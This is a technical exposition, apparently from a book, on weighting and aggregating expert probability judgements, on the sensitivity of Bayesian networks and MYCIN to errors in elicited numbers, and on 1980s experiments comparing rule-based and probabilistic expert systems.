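Performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined. But the analysts had used the same questions to choose the weights, which tilted the comparison in favour of performance weights. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the weights would do on questions that had not been used to set them. Researchers rarely have the true values of the quantities that matter, so they set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

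Clemen left out one question at a time and found no significant advantage. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues later tried every way of dividing the questions, and Colson and Cooke used every division in which 80% of the questions set the weights.

| Test | How it divided the questions | Studies | Performance weights did better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | All but one, then the one left out | 14 | 9 of 14 studies |
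| Cooke | First half and second half, each predicting the other | 13 | 20 of 26 runs |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every division | 62 | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% and 20% | 33 | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% and 20% | 49 | 42 of 49 studies |

If the two kinds of weight were equally good, the probability of a result of 26 or more out of 33 would be 0.001. The last two rows overlap because the 49 studies extend the earlier set of 33. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, who also left out one question at a time, found a significant advantage in 28 studies but not when they extended the set to 40.

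Cooke argues that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 chance of heads, another gives it 0.2, and it has landed heads and tails equally often. If the weights depend on how well each expert predicted the tosses, the experts get equal weight and the combined probability of tails is 0.5. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, so the combined probability of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the missing tail gets only 0.32. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Leaving out a question therefore shifts weight towards the expert who predicted it worst.

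Performance weights outperform equal weights on new questions because they are more precise. In the 49 studies, they had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54), but were much more informative. Both calibration scores are respectable, so a user gets narrower ranges with little loss of reliability. The combined score of performance weights averaged 2.1 times that of equal weights in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and only 1.2 times in the others. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weights did better than equal weights on the questions used to set them, but worse on new questions however the questions were divided. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst who finds this pattern might use equal weights for that panel.

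For single best estimates, the weights matter less than how the analyst combines the answers. Cooke and colleagues found that errors from a plain average of the experts' medians were typically 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and averaging whole distributions. Weighting reduced the remaining errors by only about 12%, and the weights were based on the same questions used to measure those errors. On new questions, however, Eggstaff's team found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the true value than the equally weighted median 74% of the time.

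### Objections to performance weights

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe objected in 2015 that unequal weights were unlikely to help much, because expertise is hard to measure reliably. An expert may do badly on seed questions because of fatigue or because the questions were an unlucky choice. In his reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke pointed out that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe answered that only experiments could settle the matter.

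Cooke and colleagues later tested whether differences between experts are just noise. They shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study, to create imaginary experts with no lasting differences in skill. If the differences were noise, the average calibration of the real panel should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that noise might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. The test shows that some experts are consistently better on seed questions, but an analyst must still assume that the same experts are better on the questions that matter.

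Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report honestly on every question. Cooke's score rewards honesty only in the long run, over a large set of answers. He defends this with an example of two forecasters who each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A quadratic score, averaged over the forecasts, favours the second (0.835 against 0.665), although that forecaster's probabilities are badly calibrated. Cooke takes this as a flaw in scoring questions one by one, but anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do better with the second forecaster.

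Cooke devised the method and is an author of both of the largest recent tests, though he and his colleagues have published the data. A greater weakness is that the tests compare scores rather than decisions. Hanea and Nane say the ultimate proof would be to show that better-scoring combinations lead to different decisions, and that this does not seem possible at present.

Few studies compare the classical model with discussion. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) applied the classical model, SHELF (which uses discussion) and equal weights to judgements for planning one clinical trial. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best, but one trial with a small panel is not enough evidence to rank the methods.

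### What a panel costs

Hanea and Nane say a workshop lasts between half a day and three days. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for up to 35 questions of interest, and at least a full day to answer them. With 50 questions and three percentiles for each, an expert gives 150 numbers. Before the workshop, the analyst has to find the seed questions, which takes deep knowledge of the subject, and test them on one or two specialists, who then can't join the panel. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, the organisers spent more time agreeing on the seed questions than producing them.

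Cooke and colleagues consider the shortage of qualified analysts an even greater obstacle than time, because the analyst must be able to explain the statistics to the experts and to whoever commissioned the study. By contrast, O'Hagan and Oakley think an untrained facilitator can run SHELF competently by following the documentation.

A panel answering 50 questions a day would need about 275 working days to supply the probabilities that Nathwani alone supplied in 39 hours for the later Pathfinder. The four pathologists' discussions were a better use of their time, because one agreed definition of "rare" applies to every probability that involves it.

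The methods also suit single quantities better than tables. Analysts have rarely used the classical model for the probabilities of yes-or-no events, which need many more seed questions, and its standard software, Excalibur, doesn't support them. An analyst can instead ask for the percentage of patients with a finding, for which experts can give percentiles, but the percentages in a row must still add up to 100. SHELF's designers originally intended it for single uncertain variables (Gosling, 2018, *SHELF*). It has a tool for proportions that must sum to one, which would handle one row of a table at a time, and its fourth version has advice on dealing with many quantities.

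Organisations therefore tend to convene panels when a large decision depends on a few numbers. Regulators in Europe and the United States used the classical model for nuclear safety in the 1990s, and scientists on Montserrat used it to judge volcanic hazards during an eruption that began in 1995. SHELF's reading list includes a panel on a single quantity, the smallest change in autism symptoms that matters clinically. The World Health Organization's study of food-borne disease was unusually large, with 72 experts spread over 134 panels.

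A network builder can combine the two approaches by having one expert fill in most of the tables and asking the panel only for the numbers that could change a decision. Methods such as ranked nodes make this easier because a panel can discuss a few weights in an afternoon, but not every row of a table.

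## How accurate the elicited numbers must be

A model builder has to find out which numbers could change a decision before asking a panel of experts for them. Sensitivity analysis does this by varying an input and checking whether the model's answer, or the decision based on it, changes.

### Varying one number at a time

A one-way sensitivity analysis varies a single table entry and holds the others fixed. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients has a disease and a test detects 90% of cases, but the expert is unsure of the false-alarm rate, the share of healthy patients who test positive. If x is that rate, Bayes' theorem gives

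P(disease | positive test) = 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + x × 0.99) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99x)

False-alarm rates of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 give probabilities of 0.31, 0.15 and 0.08. If an expert can't choose between 0.02 and 0.10, the resulting probability is uncertain by a factor of almost four.

Every Bayesian network has a formula of this kind. The probability of any event is a sum of products of table entries, and each product contains x once, or 1 − x once, or neither, so the sum is a linear function of x. A posterior probability is one such sum divided by another:

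P(hypothesis | evidence) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

The constants a, b, c and d depend on the rest of the network, so a program can find the whole curve by running the network with three values of x, as Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000) explain in *Sensitivity analysis*. If a variable has more than two values, the program usually rescales the other entries in the row so that the row still sums to one. For example, if the first entry in a row of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 rises to 0.8, the others become 0.15 and 0.05.

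The curve can be flat in one place and steep in another. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, use an invented network in which a brain tumour or a raised calcium level can put a cancer patient into a coma. The output is the probability of a tumour in a patient who has raised calcium but is awake. They vary the chance of coma with raised calcium and no tumour, which starts at 0.8. Lowering it to 0.6 moves the output only from 0.13 to 0.07, but raising it to 0.99 moves the output to 0.74. The output jumps because the chance of coma with both problems stays at 0.8, so a patient who is still awake probably has a tumour. No doctor would accept that pair of numbers, but an analysis that changes one entry at a time keeps the other fixed even when both should change.

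### When the decision changes

The probability of disease can change a lot without changing the best decision. In the table, each number in the test example varies over a range that an expert might consider plausible.

| Number | Estimate | Plausible range | Probability of disease after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.31 to 0.08 |
| Prior probability | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
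| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.14 to 0.16 |

The first patient in the worked case had a treatment threshold of about 0.06. All the probabilities in the table are higher, so this patient should accept treatment whichever values are right, and refining any single number would be wasted work.

The second patient, who dreaded the treatment, had a threshold of about 0.18. For this patient the false-alarm rate matters, because treatment is worthwhile only if the rate is below about 4%. The elicitor can therefore ask just whether the rate is above or below 4%, which an expert may find much easier than giving an exact figure. The detection rate still doesn't matter, because even a test that caught every case would bring the probability only to 0.17.

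A wrong choice near the threshold also loses little. If H is the harm of needless treatment and B is the benefit of needed treatment, treating a patient who has probability p of disease gains (H + B) × (p − t), where t is the threshold. For the second patient, H + B is 0.55. If the expert says 2% and the true false-alarm rate is 5%, the patient accepts treatment they should refuse and loses 0.55 × (0.182 − 0.154), or 0.015. If the true rate is 10%, the loss is 0.054.

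### Rough numbers first

Coupé and colleagues built an elicitation procedure around this kind of analysis because experts often resist giving probabilities when they feel they have to be exact. The procedure has four steps, which the elicitor repeats.

1. The expert quickly gives a rough value for every entry, with an interval that probably contains the true value. The interval should be too wide rather than too narrow.
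2. A program varies each entry, and if possible each pair of entries, over its interval. It records the effect on several outputs, including the probabilities for typical patients.
3. For the entries with the largest effects, the elicitor checks whether a better source exists, such as a panel, a further search of the literature, new data or a slower method such as lotteries.
4. The elicitor decides whether the improvement is worth its cost, for example whether it would lead to more correct diagnoses. If so, the expert or the new source supplies a better value.

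The cycle ends when the network performs well enough, when further refinement isn't worth the effort, or when the experts have nothing more to add. Analysts have to recheck entries that seemed unimportant before in each round, because refining one number can change the effect of another.

The intervals matter as much as the curves do. Coupé and colleagues use an earlier version of the brain tumour network, in which the probability that a patient will fall into a coma within three years is 0.32:

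| Entry | Estimate | Probability of coma as the entry goes from 0 to 1 | Expert's interval | Probability of coma over that interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, if the cancer has spread | 0.20 | 0.31 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.316 to 0.329 |
| Raised calcium, if the cancer has spread | 0.80 | 0.22 to 0.34 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.314 to 0.326 |
| Raised calcium, if it has not spread | 0.20 | 0.21 to 0.78 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.29 to 0.38 |

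The third entry is clearly the most worth refining. The second has a steeper effect than the first, but the expert is so much surer of it that refining the first is slightly more useful.

In large networks, many probabilities can't affect a given output. ALARM, a network for monitoring patients, has 571 probabilities. With no observations, only three can influence the output that Coupé and colleagues chose, and 54 can once the program has a typical patient's findings. But in a network for children with a heart defect, a typical patient's findings brought the count to 491 of 807, so the share that can influence the output depends on the network. Even within one network, a probability that is irrelevant for one patient may be crucial for another with different findings.

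Coupé and colleagues admitted that they had little practical experience with the procedure. They had tried it only in a preliminary experiment on a heart-disease network and were starting to use it on the oesophagus network. The first step still requires an answer for every entry, so the procedure shortens the careful part of elicitation without reducing the number of questions.

### MYCIN on a coarser scale

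An early test of how much the numbers mattered used a rule-based system. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper took the ten meningitis cases from MYCIN's formal evaluation and ran them again after rounding the certainty factor of every rule. MYCIN stored factors on a scale with a thousand steps between 0 and 1, and they reduced this to as few as two. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results:

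| Steps between 0 and 1 | Positive factors available | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Multiples of 0.1 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | Multiples of 0.2 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | Multiples of 0.25 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The last row rounds factors to the nearest half, which is a drastic change. The two most common factors for uncertain rules were 0.8, which became 1 (certainty), and 0.2, which became 0. The treatment still stayed the same in seven cases.

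MYCIN's developers gave several reasons for this. The program's chains of reasoning were short, and the conditions of its rules were often certain, so it seldom multiplied one rough number by another. Most conclusions came from a single rule, so it seldom had to combine certainty factors. One drug often works against many organisms, so a wrong list of organisms could still lead to the right prescription. Only the last reason is specific to medicine, and it would not hold in a field where every diagnosis needs its own treatment.

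The experiment had only ten cases, and they tested the rules together rather than individually. Three years earlier, Clancey had argued that MYCIN was insensitive to changes in factors above its 0.2 cutoff. Yu replied that this was certainly not true of the meningitis rules. Five-step rounding turns the small factors in those rules, such as 0.05 and 0.15, into 0 and 0.2. This rounding did not change the treatments in any of the ten cases, but it changed the organism lists in three.

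### Adding noise to a medical network

Some researchers doubted that anyone could obtain probabilities precise enough for a large Bayesian network. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues tested this in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* by deliberately distorting the probabilities in networks for liver and bile diseases. They took the networks from CPCS, a 365-variable knowledge base descended from INTERNIST, whose frequency scores they converted into probabilities. Exact calculation on all of CPCS was impractical, so they used three parts of it, with 42, 146 and 245 variables.

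Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996), in *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*, describe the design. Real patients were too few, so the full network generated the cases, and the researchers knew which diseases each imaginary patient had. Each case came in five stages, from the complaints a patient would volunteer to the results of a biopsy. The team then changed each probability p by adding random noise to the logarithm of its odds:

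log₁₀(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) + e

where e comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Working with odds keeps the result between 0 and 1. With σ = 1, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten, so a probability of 0.8 could easily become 0.98 or 0.29. The team used σ = 1, 2 and 3, and spoiled three kinds of number separately: the noisy-OR strengths that link causes to effects, the leaks and the priors. With ten noisy copies for each combination, plus the originals, they had 273 networks and 291,200 runs.

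Their score was the average probability that a network gave to the truth, whether a disease was present or absent. Without noise, the score reached 0.978 once all the findings were in. Noise always lowered the score, and noise in the links lowered it most, but the team judged the losses modest given how much they had distorted the numbers. Noise in the links made the networks underestimate the probability of diseases the patient had, and noise in the leaks made them overestimate the probability of absent diseases.

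Part of the explanation is that a patient with many findings usually ends up with a probability near 0 or 1, and moderate noise hardly moves such a probability. The other part is the score. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. System A gives every such patient a probability of 0.7, and system B gives 1.0 to half of them at random and 0.4 to the rest. Both systems score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, because B's errors average out. (The paper's arithmetic has 0.56, a slip that does not affect the comparison.)

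Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues present this as a reason not to worry about random noise, but it is also a weakness of the test, because each patient is treated according to a single probability, not the average. If the threshold for treatment is 0.5, A treats everyone with these findings and B leaves half of them untreated for no reason. The Brier score separates the two systems, with an average penalty of 0.21 for A and 0.30 for B. The team acknowledge that their own score is not a proper scoring rule. They also argue that decisions should be at least as robust as diagnoses, since many errors in a probability don't cross any threshold, but this holds only if their score detects the errors.

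Oniśko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the experiment on Hepar II, a 70-variable network for diagnosing liver disease, using the records of 699 patients. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added noise, probably because noise tends to increase the small priors of all the diseases. But for individual patients, the probabilities changed enough to alter which disease was most probable.

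They then counted correct diagnoses instead, using Hepar II and seven smaller networks that a program had learned from public medical data. Accuracy fell in every network as the noise grew, but noise with σ below about 0.2 made little difference. At σ = 0.2, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by 1.6, which moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.61 or 0.39 and a probability of 0.01 to 0.016 or 0.006. In Hepar II, errors in the tables for laboratory tests did the most damage.

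This margin is much narrower than the first experiments suggested, but an expert who rounds to the nearest 5% in the middle of the scale would still stay within it. Experts may not always be that accurate, though. When the physicians who judged patients with a cough were most confident of pneumonia, their odds were wrong by a factor of more than 30. However, they were estimating the probability of the disease given the findings, and most tables require the probability of the findings given the disease.

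### How far one error can spread

Experiments cover only the networks that someone has tried. Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, proved a limit that holds for every network. If an elicitor changes an entry for a yes-or-no variable, the odds of any output change by at most the same factor as the odds of the entry:

|log O′(output) − log O(output)| ≤ |log O′(entry) − log O(entry)|

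O stands for the odds before the change and O′ for the odds after it. In the test example, doubling the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.10 multiplies the odds of a false alarm by 2.11, and the odds of disease after a positive test fall by a factor of 2, just inside the limit. Lowering the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the odds of detection by a factor of 2.25, but the odds of disease after a positive test fall by a factor of only 1.125. The limit covers the worst case, and the actual effect is often much smaller.

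The builder can use the formula without running the network. The table shows how much an entry can change before the output moves more than 0.05 from its current value.

| Entry | Allowed range if the output is 0.9 | Allowed range if the output is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 to 0.150 | 0.083 to 0.120 |
| 0.01 | 0.0063 to 0.0158 | 0.0082 to 0.0122 |

Small entries need far more care than mid-range ones, and outputs near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to error than uncertain ones. Chan and Darwiche think this lower sensitivity explains part of the earlier results, because a patient with plenty of evidence has an output near 0 or 1. Errors are most dangerous when an extreme entry affects an uncertain output, and outputs are often uncertain when a doctor needs the program most.

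Their extreme case has two independent events. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and the second has a one-in-a-million chance of not happening. We then learn that either both happened or neither did. Each possibility requires one event to turn out in the unlikely way, so the two are equally probable, and the second event now has a probability of 0.5. If the expert had rounded the first event's probability down to 0, the second event's probability would come out as 0 instead. Rounding barely changes the entry but changes its odds by an infinite factor, so the theorem does not limit the error. Some of Pathfinder's probabilities are this small.

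Chan and Darwiche had started studying the question because SamIam, their program for adjusting networks, kept finding cases where small changes mattered. SamIam works backwards from an answer that an expert rejects. In one example, people are leaving a building but there is no smoke, and the network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone has tampered with the alarm. The expert thinks it should be at least 0.65. SamIam finds that either raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 or lowering the chance of a false report that people are leaving from 0.01 to 0.0047 would achieve this. No change to the entries for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving would be enough. An expert who said "about 2%" for the prior may not strongly object to 3.6%.

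Someone must still judge whether the program's suggestions are plausible. In another case the expert wanted a higher probability of fire, and one of SamIam's five suggestions was to raise the prior probability of tampering to 0.80. A change that corrects one answer can also make others worse, though the theorem limits how far they can move. When the prior for tampering rises to 0.036, the probability of fire in the first example must stay between 0.016 and 0.053, and it actually falls from 0.029 to 0.021.

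The effect of errors in several entries at once is harder to bound. Analysts rarely vary more than two entries together because the results become hard to calculate and interpret. Chan and Darwiche (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, extended their method to find the smallest joint change to several entries that would produce a required answer. *A distance measure for bounding probabilistic belief change* (2002) defines a distance between two complete probability distributions that limits how much any output can differ between them. The other approach is to draw a random value for every entry from its plausible range, run the network, and repeat until the spread of outputs is clear. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues recommend more work on this method, which is similar to the one used in the noise experiments. They warn that log-odds noise must be small to represent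 realistic doubt. With σ of 1 or more, most of the altered probabilities are near 0 or 1, far from anything the expert would have said.

### Errors that don't cancel

The noise in most of these experiments was random, pushing a diagnosis up in some places and down in others, but an expert's errors may all go the same way. If a simple-Bayes model uses 16 findings and the expert misjudges every likelihood ratio by a factor of 1.5, errors in random directions typically change the final odds by a factor of about 5, because random errors in the log odds grow with the square root of their number. If the errors all favour the same disease, the factor is 1.5¹⁶, or about 650. An expert who regularly overstates how often a disease produces its typical signs makes errors that all favour that disease.

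Oniśko and Druzdzel tested how two kinds of bias affect a network's accuracy. To imitate overconfidence, they moved some probability from the smallest entry in each row of a table to the largest. To imitate underconfidence, they did the reverse. Overconfidence did the least harm to accuracy in all eight networks, less than random noise, and underconfidence did the most. This is reassuring because experts are more often overconfident.

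But the result depends on how they defined overconfidence and accuracy. Their simulated expert always knows which value in a row is the most probable and only exaggerates it, while a real expert can be very confident in the wrong value. They also judged accuracy only by whether the true disease came first. If the evidence favours one of two equally common diseases by 2 to 1 and an overconfident expert's numbers make it 4 to 1, the same disease comes first, but its probability rises from 0.67 to 0.80, which changes the advice for a patient whose threshold is 0.75.

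Errors in the graph can do more harm than errors in the numbers. Counting the same evidence twice in the worked case multiplied the odds of Hodgkin's disease by 11. Judging that a feature appears in 45% of Hodgkin's cases instead of 55% would have changed the odds by a factor of 1.2. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues concluded from their wider set of experiments, which included leaving diseases out of the network, that getting the findings, diseases and connections right matters much more than precise numbers. They also noted that their networks used noisy-OR tables for diagnosis, and that other kinds of table, or prediction from causes to effects, might be more sensitive to errors in the numbers.

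### Experts who can't be exact

These results address one version of the experts' complaint. If an oncologist objects that a probability could as easily be 0.5 as 0.6, either value will usually do, and an analysis of the network can check this. The analysis also replaces some of the remaining questions with easier ones, such as whether a rate is above or below 4%.

The results do not help an expert who has no idea whether a complication occurs in 1 patient in 100 or 1 in 10,000. They also don't correct a bias the expert is unaware of, because the analysis varies each number only over the range the expert considers plausible. People tend to make these ranges too narrow, which is why Coupé and colleagues ask for pessimistic ones. Nobody can know whether a network is robust until someone has built it and put a rough number in every cell.

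Robustness also helped the defenders of rules, because if coarse numbers are good enough, a simple scheme such as certainty factors may be too. MYCIN's developers took the 1979 experiment as evidence that their rule set was not "fine-tuned" and did not need to be. Doyle reported that most expert systems performed the same when their builders changed the numbers by less than 30%. He concluded that the numbers did not mean quite what they seemed to, and saw this as another reason to drop them. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues thought their results gave some support to non-numerical methods. In an earlier experiment on diagnosing machines, they had replaced exact probabilities with rough orders of magnitude and found little difference when faults were rare.

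They saw one remaining advantage for probabilities, which is that the builder of a Bayesian network can tell whether a bad answer comes from a wrong number or from a wrong assumption about what depends on what. These errors are hard to separate in a rule-based system, and the system may contain wrong assumptions even if rounding its numbers barely changes its performance. The peritonitis rules, for example, give wrong answers whatever positive factors they have.

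## Experiments comparing rules with probabilistic models

Rounding MYCIN's certainty factors tested how less precise numbers affected one rule base. It could not show whether a probabilistic model of the same infections would have given better advice, or how much more work it would have taken. Answering those questions requires trying both approaches on the same problem, as researchers did in the 1980s with problems involving apple trees, motorcycles, an imaginary machine and lymph nodes.

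### Two systems for sick apple trees

Henrion and Cooley (1987), in *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering for Expert Systems*, built a rule-based system and an influence diagram for diagnosing and treating root disorders in apple trees. Their expert was a plant pathologist who had advised orchard owners for ten years. Waterlogged soil and severe cold both damage the roots and make the tree more vulnerable to a fungus called Phytophthora. A fungicide can control a moderate infection, and the main decision was whether to use it.

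*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013; first presented in 1987) describes how the influence diagram was built. The elicitor started with the orchardist's total cost in dollars and worked back to whatever affected it, leaving out anything unlikely to change the fungicide decision. The initial graph took about a day and grew to about 30 variables. Each level had an exact definition. For example, "permanent damage" meant losing 60% of this year's fruit and 15% in every later year. The pathologist usually described a probability in words first, such as "a toss-up", and then chose one of 13 round numbers.

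Some of this work turned out to be unnecessary. The table for one symptom, a loss of fine root hairs, took 18 numbers. Henrion later used a version of noisy-OR to calculate the same table from five numbers, and the largest difference from the pathologist's answers was 0.15. Another table needed 10 numbers instead of 54, with similar results.

The rules in the rule-based system ran from evidence to disorder and from disorder to treatment. The arrows in the influence diagram ran from the disorder to its symptoms and test results, but the program could reason in either direction. The diagram also had a node for other root disorders, which could explain a symptom and so make the fungus less probable.

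The systems differed most in how they handled preferences. According to Henrion and colleagues, the rules recommended fungicide whenever the evidence pointed to an infection, while the diagram compared the cost of treatment with the damage it might prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fungicide costs $10 a tree and saves 40% of infected trees, and that a tree has a 0.3 chance of infection. Treatment then saves 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the tree's value on average, so it pays only if the tree is worth more than about $83. A rule based only on infection would produce the same recommendation for a $50 tree as for a $500 one.

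The influence diagram was somewhat larger than the rules and took somewhat more effort, but it covered a wider range of cases. The two systems also had different standards of success. The builders adjusted the rules until their output matched the pathologist's judgement as closely as possible. To test the diagram, the pathologist made up eight orchard scenarios. In some of them, his value for the fungicide was much higher than the diagram's. After the analyst explained the diagram's reasoning to him, he decided that it was right and his intuition was wrong.

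This story is encouraging but weak evidence, because it involves one expert, and scenarios he invented can't show whether real trees would have done better. He may have changed his mind because he understood the problem better, or because an analyst who believed in the method explained it persuasively.

### The order of a mechanic's tests

*A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (Kalagnanam and Henrion, 2013, first presented in 1988) uses a problem that has a provably best answer. Exactly one of several parts is causing a symptom in a motorcycle engine, and a mechanic tests the parts one at a time until they find the faulty one. Each test is conclusive, and the time it takes doesn't depend on when the mechanic does it. Every order of testing ends in the same repair, so the best order is the one that takes the least time on average, and nobody has to judge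 how bad a wrong diagnosis would be.

To find it, divide the time each test takes by the probability that the part is faulty, and test the parts in order of this ratio, smallest first. The proof compares two orders that differ only in a pair of neighbouring tests. Suppose part j comes just before part k. Let c be the time a test takes, p the probability that the part is faulty, and R the probability that the mechanic gets as far as this pair. Testing j first takes, on average,

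cⱼ × R + cₖ × (R − pⱼ)

because the mechanic tests k only if j is sound. Testing k first takes

cₖ × R + cⱼ × (R − pₖ)

The swap doesn't affect the earlier tests. It doesn't affect the later ones either, since the mechanic reaches them only if both parts are sound. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the time saved by testing k first:

cⱼ × pₖ − cₖ × pⱼ

This is positive exactly when cⱼ/pⱼ > cₖ/pₖ. Swapping two adjacent parts therefore improves the order whenever the first has the larger ratio. Only an order in which the ratios never decrease has no such pair, so that order is the best.

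One mechanic gave these estimates for an engine that idles badly because of its carburettor:

| Part | Minutes to test | Probability of fault | Minutes ÷ probability | Mechanic's order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed adjustment | 15 | 0.263 | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged speed jet | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the accelerating pump | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 4 | 4 |

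(The paper prints 206 instead of 286, a slip that doesn't change the order.) The mechanic's order takes an average of

15 + 30 × 0.737 + 15 × 0.632 + 30 × 0.105 = 50 minutes

and the best order takes

15 + 15 × 0.474 + 30 × 0.211 + 30 × 0.105 = 32 minutes.

Most of the saving comes from testing for an air leak before the jet. The mechanic checked the jet first, which took 30 minutes, although the jet was rarely at fault and a leak was the most common cause and took half as long to check. By the formula, this change saves 30 × 0.526 − 15 × 0.105, or about 14 minutes. Testing for the leak before the idle speed saves another 4 minutes.

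Two mechanics each gave a testing order for five symptoms. The ratio order was faster in seven of the ten comparisons and equally fast in the other three. The average saving was 14%, although Henrion and colleagues later put it at about 20%. Nearly all of the saving came from four comparisons, in which the ratio order saved between 16% and 51%.

Kalagnanam and Henrion scored both orders with the mechanic's own estimates. The ratio order is by definition the best one for those estimates, so it could not have scored worse than the other. The researchers did not time any repairs, so the result shows only how far each mechanic's habits departed from his own estimates.

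The estimates might have been wrong and the habits right, so they also calculated how large the errors would have to be for the ratio order to lose its advantage. They assumed that each true value had a 70% chance of lying between the estimate divided by some factor and the estimate multiplied by the same factor. The ratio order stayed better up to a factor of about 2.5, which gives a test estimated at 15 minutes a 70% chance of taking between 6 and 38 minutes. Very rough estimates can therefore still give a better order, at least if the errors are random.

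The mechanics gave test times that differed by up to a factor of three, though they ranked the tests for each symptom in the same order. They also disagreed about which parts failed most often, probably because dealership mechanics see new motorcycles and those in independent garages see older ones. Their rules sometimes differed markedly too. If probabilities and times are recorded separately, a garage can replace the dealership's probabilities but keep its times and calculate a new order, whereas a rule that gives only the order has to be elicited again.

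A third mechanic refused to give any rules. He said the right tests by eye and ear would locate any fault, but he could not describe them except to say that they came from long experience.

The two who gave rules agreed that the ratio orders were workable. One was surprised by the difference, but accepted that the new order was faster after an explanation. The other rejected it because his own order followed the chain of causes through the engine, which he thought was a better way to search. One possible reason for such a preference is that tests along the same path may take less time together if checking one part means removing another. The model leaves this out because it assumes that each test takes the same time in any order.

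Kalagnanam and Henrion had asked for the fastest order, but they suspected that mechanics may have learned over the years to take as long as a customer would consider reasonable, since that earns them more.

### Sixty volunteers and an imaginary machine

A study with one or two experts can't easily separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013) made this criticism of the apple-tree study in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* and designed a controlled experiment, which dates from about 1989. They recruited 60 colleagues at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas who were interested in artificial intelligence, from experienced knowledge engineers to newcomers.

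The experimenters first trained the volunteers to be experts on an imaginary machine. Each volunteer saw a temperature and a pressure, guessed whether the machine was working or malfunctioning, and then learned the answer. The machine malfunctioned 10% of the time when both readings were normal, 20% when only one was high, and 90% when both were high. The volunteers weren't told these figures. They continued until they were right about 85% of the time over 20 trials in a row, close to the best possible score of 87%.

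Each volunteer then built a small diagnostic system with one of six methods, ten people to a method:

- EMYCIN, which is MYCIN's rules and certainty factors without the medical knowledge.
- PROSPECTOR's rules, which need two strengths each, plus prior odds.
- A probability model, which needs the chance of a malfunction for each of the four combinations of readings.
- Linear regression, which starts from a base probability and adds a fixed amount for each high reading.
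- Fuzzy set theory, in which a reading can be partly "high".
- Dempster-Shafer theory, in which evidence can support a conclusion to some degree and leave the rest of the belief uncommitted, instead of assigning it to the opposite conclusion.

The volunteers tested and adjusted their systems until they were satisfied. Vaughan and colleagues then ran each system on 30 new cases. The last two columns of the table show how strongly the volunteers thought a single high reading pointed to a malfunction, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The true probability was 0.2 for both columns.

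| Method | Accuracy, readings agree | Accuracy, readings conflict | Strength of high pressure alone | Strength of high temperature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Probability model | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Linear regression | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Fuzzy sets | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

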